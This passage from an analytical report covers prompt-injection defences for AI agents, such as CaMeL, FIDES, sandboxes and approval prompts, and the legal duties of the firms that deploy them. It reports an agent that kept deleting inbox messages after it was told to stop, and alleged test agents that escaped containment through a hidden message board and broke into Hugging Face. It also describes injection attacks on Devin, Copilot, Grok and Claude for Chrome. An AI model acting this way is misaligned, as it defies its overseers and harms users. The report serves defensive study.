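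This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks from each of three sets and a single attack template. In the office set, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the averages depend on the banking and messaging sets. The disguised attacks' milder wording may also have made them less likely to hijack the agent, even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues did not run the intensive automated searches that have broken many filters, and they suggest that an attack using only permitted actions might succeed.

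*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds revising its attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can reliably find a stored password, but it would be less reliable at detecting a confidential plan that the model had paraphrased.

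Sandboxes are even simpler. The deployer puts only the files needed for the job inside and sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy that permits a short list of destinations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent as far as possible. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a coding agent, that used two web pages. The first contained instructions to start a web server on Devin's machine that exposed its files, and then to visit the second page. The second contained instructions to open the server to the internet and report the address. A filter that inspects pages separately may miss an attack divided in this way, but a network rule that blocks incoming connections and unlisted destinations stops the disclosure regardless of how many pages the attack uses.

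If the list of permitted destinations includes a site that accepts uploads from anyone, such as a public code host, a hijacked agent can send files there. The agent can also damage anything inside the sandbox, so a coding agent may still add a security flaw to the program it is supposed to repair.

### When the next step depends on the text

Containment reduces an agent's usefulness most when the agent has to act on what it reads. Few tasks in AgentDojo require this; *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a new plan partway through. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's own benchmark need one, and all include useful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page telling the buyer to log in first. *AgentDyn* found that CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their function on these tasks. Progent also performed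 worse, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. A later revision of *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that none combined reliable security, usefulness and speed. Those that restricted the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

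Better engineering may reduce these losses, but some are inherent in the problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete a particular file. The same command could be cleanup a user asked for or an attacker's sabotage, so a policy that considers only the command has to allow both or refuse both. Labels that record who wrote the instruction help, but they cannot settle whether to allow the command when a user tells the agent to do whatever an outsider's email requests.

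In November 2026 Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL with a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. None of 40 standard AgentDojo attacks worked on the model even without a defence. The researchers then had another model rewrite the attacks. Each rewritten attack concerned the user's own task, took effect only under a stated condition and changed the content of an action instead of adding one. Seven of the 40 succeeded against the undefended agent and one succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 tasks with that defence. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to delete injected instructions, let through three attacks, and the agent completed 36 tasks with it.

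With so few cases, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, though the difference between 11 completed tasks and 36 is unlikely to be. On this evidence alone, buying the filter would be sensible. But nobody had tuned the attacks to beat either defence, and filters have done far worse against attacks tuned to beat them.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to containment. They accept that label-based designs can cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But many real agents stop to ask a person before doing anything important, and labels can show which actions are safe to take without asking. In their tests, basic label tracking cut approvals by up to a third with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, cut them by up to almost half.

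Prudentia reduces the number of approvals a user must give, partly by asking them to endorse a whole email as trustworthy. If the email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is risky when the email contains hidden text, such as a paragraph in white letters, because the user would be endorsing something they could not see. Chang and colleagues point out that a person's inspection only helps if the screen shows everything the model receives.

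The burden of containment in Hand's formula therefore depends heavily on what staff ask the office assistant to do. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as ones where the choice of steps depends on the data, compared with about 44% of its banking tasks. A firm that mostly wants summaries and searches can adopt a strict design with only a modest loss of usefulness. An agent that pays bills according to emailed instructions loses much more, though a hijacking could also cost the firm much more.

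### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's strongest guarantee is that the email cannot add a tool call if the planning model writes its program before the email arrives and the interpreter runs only that program. This holds however many times an attacker tries, which measuring the success rate of attacks could not establish. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter has no bugs and that the user's request is trustworthy. The second assumption fails if an employee pastes a supplier's paragraph into the request.

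Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data cannot flow directly to a place where an unauthorised person could read it. The proof assumes that the model is deterministic and the labels are correct. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. For example, if an assistant acknowledges a supplier's email only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the supplier could infer the merger from receiving an acknowledgement, even if the message contains nothing confidential. Preventing all such leaks would mean banning almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

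*The LLMbda Calculus* proves a stronger result, that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system treats as trusted. The theorem applies to a formal model of an agent, so a deployer would have to show that its software matches the model. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists a machine-checked proof among the steps still needed for enterprise use, and warns that the time an operation takes can also leak information.

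Plans with branches create another gap. An agent that operates websites by clicking has to plan for several possible pages, and an attacker can alter a page to make the agent take a harmful branch that the plan already allows. For example, if the plan is to buy a substitute when the usual product is out of stock, a seller could falsely display "out of stock" and get the order without injecting any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and notes that policies are hard to write for clicks, because what a click does depends on the page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking each web request against the addresses and form fields that the approved branch permits, where a map of the site is available.

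All of these proofs depend on labels that somebody has to assign. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a user installed security instructions as a trusted resource for Claude, and an attacker had used invisible characters to hide an instruction in them to run a command. Stored notes can cause the same problem if the software treats them as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A careful deployer would reverse that default, although staff would then face more refusals.

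A proof also cannot show that the deployer chose the right policy. If the firm's policy lets the assistant email price lists to any address in the customer database, and strangers can add themselves to that database through a web form, the interpreter will follow the policy and let the assistant send them the lists. The guarantees also don't cover false text. A hostile invoice can lead the quarantined model to report a total of $50 instead of $500 without triggering any forbidden action, and preventing such harm is expressly outside CaMeL's aims.

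The success rates for Progent, Cheng and Tsao's split, and Twin Agent are measurements, and only parts of these designs give firm guarantees. A reader with no mail tool cannot send mail, and Progent's proxy refuses any call that its current rules forbid. But no proof rules out the reader's summary misleading the actor, a model writing a careless rule, or a short hint hijacking the agent that has the tools.

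Evidence from working products is scarce. The figures above for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all come from simulated offices, banks and shops. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of AI models sold as online services, found that researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks. But large suppliers do sell simple fixed limits, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Anthropic's restrictions on which web addresses Claude can fetch.

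### The designs compared

The costs below come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | What it blocks | Cost | Tasks it rules out or does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with restricted network | Access to files outside the sandbox; traffic to unlisted destinations | Setting up the sandbox and maintaining the list | Open-ended web research; work on live systems |
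| Action selector | Every action not on a fixed list | Little computing; people must define each action | Anything that requires the model to read a result |
| Reader and actor (Cheng and Tsao) | Use of the mail tool by the model that reads the email | A second agent for each task | Actions that need details missing from the summary |
| Twin Agent | Long injections reaching the agent with tools | A second agent at each step | Steps that need more detail than a short hint can hold |
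| CaMeL | New tool calls; sending data to people who may not read it | 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84%; nearly three times the tokens; 11 of 40 tasks in Chang and colleagues' test | Tasks that need a new plan after reading untrusted text |
| FIDES | Consequential actions influenced by untrusted text; sending data to people who may not read it | Office tasks down from 75% to 59% and banking tasks from 98.8% to 52.5%, with GPT-4o | Following instructions in an outsider's file or email |
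| Progent | Tool calls that break the current rules | Tasks completed under attack down from 45% to 27%; about 15 times the model calls, on a small model | Jobs with many tools, or with needs that are hard to state in advance |

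## Running the system: approvals, records, warnings and response

Several containment designs leave the hard cases to a person. For example, if CaMeL's interpreter blocks the price list from being sent to a supplier it cannot identify, the firm can let the employee decide whether to send it. The protection then depends on the employee deciding well, and studies of people approving agents' actions have had discouraging results.

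### Which actions need a person

A deployer should reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo or that reach outsiders, when a fixed rule can't decide. For the office assistant, these include sending a file to a new address and changing who can open a folder. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a security company's report, adds publishing anything and writing outside the agent's workspace. It advises refusing such actions when nobody is there to approve them.

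Ordinary software should trigger the request for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes training the model itself to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In tests, the model asked 91.0% of the time, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and almost always before payments, permission changes and high-stakes messages. But those tests concerned the agent's own mistakes, and an attacker who hijacks the model can also try to stop it from asking. The training is therefore a form of hardening and doesn't set a fixed limit.

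### What the approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

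Researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Participants who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the command, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log. When the prompt organised those same facts around a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows, the rate was 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance.

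Better approval prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the full statement and 16 with the short description, and participants approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the full statement. The statement also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, so an approver would get no useful statement about the violations it missed.

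Many approval prompts in real products give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

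### Approval by habit

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

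Auto mode, Anthropic's action classifier, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a replacement for the prompts when it published these results. The testers were also working on other people's code, and nobody had designed the commands to fool the classifier. When Apollo Research designed attacks to fool it, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

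Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

People outside the software industry may be more careful, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that they also approve many actions nobody requested. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules referred to them. The rules group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the first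 group, though Yan did not assign everyone in it at random. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

Such results affect the earlier example under Hand's formula, in which requiring approval for messages to unfamiliar addresses cost $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 0.6%. That reduction assumes that employees catch 70% of hostile messages. If they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, approval reduces the expected loss by only about $13,600 a year, less than it costs. The firm would not be negligent to leave approval out, but it could hardly call approval an adequate safeguard.

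Approval is worthwhile in this example if employees catch at least 30%. Fewer requests, with more explanation in each, might achieve that. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

### What to record

After an attack on the office assistant, an ordinary mail log would show that the assistant sent a file, but not which email led it to. The firm should record the user's request, the source of every text the model read, and each tool call with its full arguments and result. It should also record the model version, the permissions in force, and what any approver saw. Software outside the model should write the log, because a hijacked model's account of its actions is unreliable.

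Tool results belong in the log even when they come from a reputable supplier. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that the cloud provider had answered some queries with text telling the customer's AI agent to send back details such as the computer's login name and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent complied. A developer discovered the text because he could read the full response and repeat the request.

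Staff should watch for failed tool commands, as David C recommends, and for one sender trying many versions of a similar message. Adversa AI also recommends alerts for suspicious sequences of actions, such as an agent reading a web page, running code and then contacting an unfamiliar server. Each step can be normal for a coding agent, but together they may indicate theft.

A complete log is also a privacy problem. It duplicates much of the firm's mailbox, including messages from outsiders who do not know the assistant exists, and gives a thief one place to look. It also lets managers monitor staff closely. The firm could keep tool calls and message identifiers for a year, but delete the full text sooner and restrict access to investigators. But some of the attacks described below worked for more than two months after researchers reported them, and a firm that kept text for only 30 days could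 not establish what attackers had taken before that.

### When a warning is enough

English law on dangerous premises is a useful comparison. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning protects the occupier only if it is enough to make the visitor reasonably safe. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), Lord Denning gave the example of a rotten footbridge. A warning sign is not enough if the bridge is the only way in, but it may be enough if it directs visitors to a safe bridge nearby.

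A notice that the office assistant "may be vulnerable to prompt injection" does little to protect an employee who has to use the assistant and cannot see instructions hidden in white text on a white background. A notice telling employees to confirm new bank details by phone, using a number from the firm's own records, gives them something effective to do. American product law also limits reliance on warnings. The Third Restatement requires a seller to adopt a reasonable safer design where a warning would leave significant risk, so a seller that could have shipped the assistant with outside mail turned off cannot rely on a paragraph in the manual.

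People also miss attacks while they are working. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with assistants they had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Security warnings often made participants trust the assistant more. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check. A message beside the send button saying that the firm has never written to this address would meet both conditions.

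A warning can also come too late. The Hacker News (July 2026) described a red banner in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, warning users that Claude could now take most actions online. When the extension was started in one particular way, the banner appeared only after Claude could already take those actions.

A warning to users does not protect the supplier whose prices leak, because the supplier never received it. An employee's decision to ignore a warning may matter in a disciplinary hearing, but an employer is generally liable to outsiders for its employees' carelessness at work.

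### Leaks in products already in use

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider steal information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's email and files. The user did not have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. BleepingComputer reported that Aim found the attack in January and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May.

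Copilot already loaded images only from approved web addresses, but the list was too broad, as Willison explains, and data could leave through an address on it. Microsoft's repair stopped EchoLeak. In August 2026, however, researchers got Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

Asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise a hostile web page was enough to expose the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the current conversation. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report, and Adversa published its findings the next day without the attack text. Adversa identified no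 real victims.

xAI had received similar reports before. In 2024 the researcher behind Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed the company another way to leak users' chats, which three consenting users reproduced at the first attempt. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

The forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome, made public in July 2026, put the user's email, latest document and calendar at risk. Manifold Security had reported it on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem. On 7 July, eight releases later, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, and The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July. Neither Manifold nor The Hacker News identified a victim.

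Anthropic had partly limited the damage in May, after an earlier report by the security company LayerX. It restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so a rogue extension could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But three of those tasks read private data. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that the change limited the requests outsiders could make without restricting who could make them. By default, users still had to click an approval box, but they could turn that off.

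Anthropic was faster to fix a different flaw in the same extension, taking 20 days after a report in December 2025, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. That fix tightened a check on which websites could send commands to the extension, which is much easier than making a model ignore hostile text.

Flaws without such a repair tend to stay open. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes attacks that Zenity, a security company, reported to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026. The flaws were still unpatched when Zenity published the attacks in August 2026. Anthropic had classed Zenity's reports as "informative". The attack on OpenAI's browser, Atlas, used its intended ability to read one website and act on another. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from clicking the final purchase button on Amazon, but in Zenity's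 demonstration Atlas prompted Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

Evidence of criminal use is still limited. In November 2025, OpenAI observed that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection in significant numbers. That observation is now a poor basis for planning, because *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. The report does not establish how many people they have harmed.

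### From general knowledge to notice

A deployer that has read the NCSC's warnings knows that some text may eventually hijack its assistant. From a report of a specific vulnerability, it learns which product leaks, what data can escape and how to reproduce the attack. The report can change both sides of Hand's formula. The attack is more likely because a working method exists, and a precaution may be cheaper because the company can turn off one feature instead of redesigning the product.

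Suppose turning off the office assistant's web access for a month would cost the firm $20,000. If the yearly chance of a $5 million loss through web access is 2%, the expected loss for one month is about $8,300, and the firm can reasonably leave web access on. If a report of a working attack raises the chance for that month to 2%, the expected loss is $100,000, and leaving web access on is negligent even though the product has not changed.

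English courts have held people responsible for dangers they did not create once they knew about them. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a council had laid a drainage pipe on the defendants' land without permission and put its protective grating in the wrong place. The person who cleaned the ditch for the defendants knew about the pipe. About three years later it blocked and flooded a neighbour's garden, and the House of Lords held the defendants liable for not taking the simple step that would have prevented the flood. The case is only an analogy, because it concerned nuisance between neighbours, but it suggests that a firm cannot claim ignorance of a problem reported to its support desk, even if the desk never passed the report on. In the United States, consciously ignoring a serious report may also expose a company to punitive damages.

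The developer and the deployer can receive notice at different times. Between January and June 2025, Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, while most firms using Copilot had only general knowledge. After Adversa's publication, a firm whose staff used Grok could also know about the leak. The firm couldn't repair Grok, but it could tell staff not to open web pages in conversations containing client information. Reports can be wrong, but a company that investigates one and records a good reason for closing it is in a much better position than one that never tried to reproduce the attack.

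### Responding to a report

A deployer needs a public address for security reports and someone able to test them. It should accept reports that don't include a complete attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026) told seven browser vendors how a hijacked agent could carry data between websites that browsers normally keep apart. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is a poor reason, because some injections are widely expected to succeed, and a report showing what a hijacked agent could reach is useful even if the researcher has not hijacked one.

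Once staff confirm a report, they should be able to turn off the affected tool or channel without shutting down everything else. The switch has to work outside the model, for instance by cancelling the agent's credentials. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though it had been told to confirm first, and kept going when she told it to stop.

Turning off one feature may leave the same weakness in others. In November 2026 Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an agent on a computer, after a researcher found that a browser extension could use it to run code on that computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman argues that other Claude features share the underlying design. After disabling a feature, the deployer should therefore check whether other features give the same outsider the same access.

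The deployer should then use its records to find out whose data leaked and tell those people, whether or not they are customers. Statutes set deadlines for some of these notices, but even where no statute applies, a notice lets people limit the harm. A supplier that knows its prices have leaked can revise a bid, and contacts who learn that an invoice from a genuine address was false can stop the payment. If the records cannot show who was affected, the deployer may have to notify everyone who might have been.

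Before restoring the feature, staff should repeat the reported attack and variations on it, and keep the whole set to run again whenever the model changes. An attack's success rate can shift without explanation. Adversa AI used the same technique to bypass safety rules in Google's Gemini, and the technique's success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed a filter or the model, and a later update could make the attack work again.

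Staff should also check the settings after an update. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new coding sessions on several plans, so its classifier replaced most approval prompts. Accounts with a fixed setting kept it. A deployer that had promised a client that a person would approve every command, and relied on the old default, could have broken that promise without changing any settings.

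## What statutes, regulators and contracts require, and of whom

Besides keeping its promises to clients, a deployer must comply with statutes, as must its suppliers. None of the main statutes mentions prompt injection. Most require security "appropriate" to the risk, which means weighing the burden of precautions against the danger, as courts do in negligence cases.

| Rule | Who must comply | Date | Effect when a flaw has no fix |
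|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: product security | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | 11 December 2027 | Unsettled |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | The same manufacturers | 11 September 2026 | They must report attacks even without a fix |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Appropriate resilience, oversight and monitoring |
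| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data | 25 May 2018 | Security appropriate to the risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Lack of a fix is no defence |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Most American businesses | In force | Precautions whose benefits justify their costs |
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | Defendants who developed, modified or used AI | 1 January 2026 | No change to the precautions required |

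### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on manufacturers. A firm that installs an office assistant for its own staff has none of these duties unless it also sells the assistant under its own name or in modified form. The Act covers an assistant supplied as an app or browser extension, along with the cloud service the app depends on, but it generally does not cover one that customers reach only through a website.

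From December 2027 manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" under the Cyber Resilience Act annex reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. The requirement applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment. Without these limits, it would ban every agent that reads outside text, since prompt injection is known, exploitable and impossible to remove. The Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Essential cybersecurity requirements*, combines the size of a loss with its likelihood, much as Hand's formula does.

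A manufacturer might also argue that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, and that only a specific hole such as EchoLeak counts as a vulnerability. This is unlikely to succeed, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "weakness" or "susceptibility". The manufacturer has a more promising argument in the word "exploitable", which under the Act means that an adversary could effectively use the flaw "under practical operational conditions". For example, if the mail tool refuses every outside address, a hijacked assistant cannot use it to email a file to a stranger, even though the model is as easy to hijack as before.

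On that reading, containment can make a vulnerable model fit to sell, but a filter that fails after a few hundred attempts probably cannot. Other parts of the annex support this reading by requiring manufacturers to limit the points an attacker can reach and to reduce the impact of incidents. But no court has ruled on the question, and the reading does not work well for false summaries, which an attacker can make the model produce however tightly the manufacturer restricts its tools.

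National authorities can order changes to a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant risk, or make the manufacturer recall it. Fines for breaching the security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties are already in force. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so the lack of a fix delays only that report. The smallest companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. The duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. A company could therefore receive a report like Adversa AI's on Grok, with no known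 victims, and not have to notify the authorities under this rule.

### High-risk systems and personal data

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs or behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The CV-scoring tool in David C's example is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, but an ordinary office assistant usually isn't high-risk.

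These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure. They will apply eight months later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, warns against calling them a delay to the whole Act, because the regulation rolled back nothing already in force.

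Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider does not breach it merely because prompt injection remains possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The provider's instructions can therefore add to the deployer's duties. If they require recruiters to strip hidden text from CVs, a recruiter that skips this step breaches the Act, even though stripping hidden text would not stop an injection written in visible text.

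The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the office assistant whenever it handles personal data. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It applies to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and to any processor that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the firm is the controller, and the assistant's vendor is normally a processor.

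The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar breach in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. In negligence, by contrast, the claimant has to prove carelessness. A firm that kept its lists of inputs and powers, with its reasons for rejecting particular limits, can use them as evidence, while a firm that switched on a vendor's defaults has very little to offer. Britain kept the wording of Article 32 after leaving the EU, though its courts need not follow this decision.

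### Defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. EU countries must apply it through their own laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a criminal's act contributed to the damage.

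The directive keeps a state-of-the-art defence. Like the defence in the English Act of 1987, it covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so it does not cover a known defect that nobody knows how to repair. A manufacturer would therefore have to argue that an agent open to prompt injection is still as safe as people are entitled to expect, which is easier to argue if the agent has narrow powers.

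The directive does not cover the leaked price list. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Business property and business data are excluded. A family could claim the cost of recovering photographs that a hijacked assistant deleted. If the assistant instead sent the photographs to a stranger, the family would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

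### American statutes

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair as well as deceptive practices. The Guess case concerned a false promise, but the FTC can act against unreasonable data security even when a company has made no false promise. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A federal appeals court confirmed that this power covers data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group that hackers had broken into three times.

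In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an FTC order to run a "reasonable" security programme because it was too vague to enforce. An order forbidding an agent to email customer records to unlisted addresses would avoid that problem, so the FTC has a practical reason to ask for containment. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and victims cannot sue under section 5. It confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

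Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, added by AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers model developers, deployers and users. The section creates no duty of care, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. A deployer sued over prompt injection would rarely need the barred argument, since it can blame whoever wrote the injected instructions.

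In 2026, by contrast, Colorado's SB 189 removed a duty from the state's 2024 AI law that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The duty would have applied to prompt injection only in unusual cases, such as a hijacked hiring tool that marked down applicants of one race. Still, it was a rare example of a legislature writing reasonable care into a law about AI.

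### What guidance is worth in court

The nearest thing to a rule for a flaw with no fix is in TS 104 223, a baseline for AI security published in 2025 by ETSI, a European standards body. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under it, a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the organisations operating the system, which must tell their users. Developers and operators must also limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions.

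In the United States, NIST's 2025 report on attacks on machine learning suggests designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. In January 2026 NIST asked for evidence on how to secure agents. Private companies can ignore its guidance unless they have agreed to follow it.

Courts treat such documents as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that until the late 1980s an ordinary employer could rely on an official code about factory noise, even though noise below the code's limit could damage some workers' hearing. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, because many American courts treat a breach without an excuse as negligence in itself. Complying with the statute does not guarantee that a company was careful enough.

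Some states give guidance more legal force. An Ohio law of 2018 gives companies a defence to certain negligence claims after a data breach if their written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including several of NIST's. The defence depends on the programme as a whole, so a company could qualify even if it had not applied the framework to its AI assistant and had left the assistant with far too much access.

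Guidance on agents mostly recommends narrow permissions. The employers in *Baker* could show they had stayed within an official limit, but a firm that connected its assistant to every file and to outside mail could not.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Two California lawsuits will test some of these laws on AI agents, though no outside attacker had hijacked the agents involved. While OpenAI was testing agents in July 2026, the agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September.

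According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and give them access only to an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. The agents turned the tool into a hidden message board and, by 26 May, used a flaw in it to get online. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July, then resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers. If the dates are right, the episode resembles the industrial breaches in which intruders used an unsecured connection that the plant needed.

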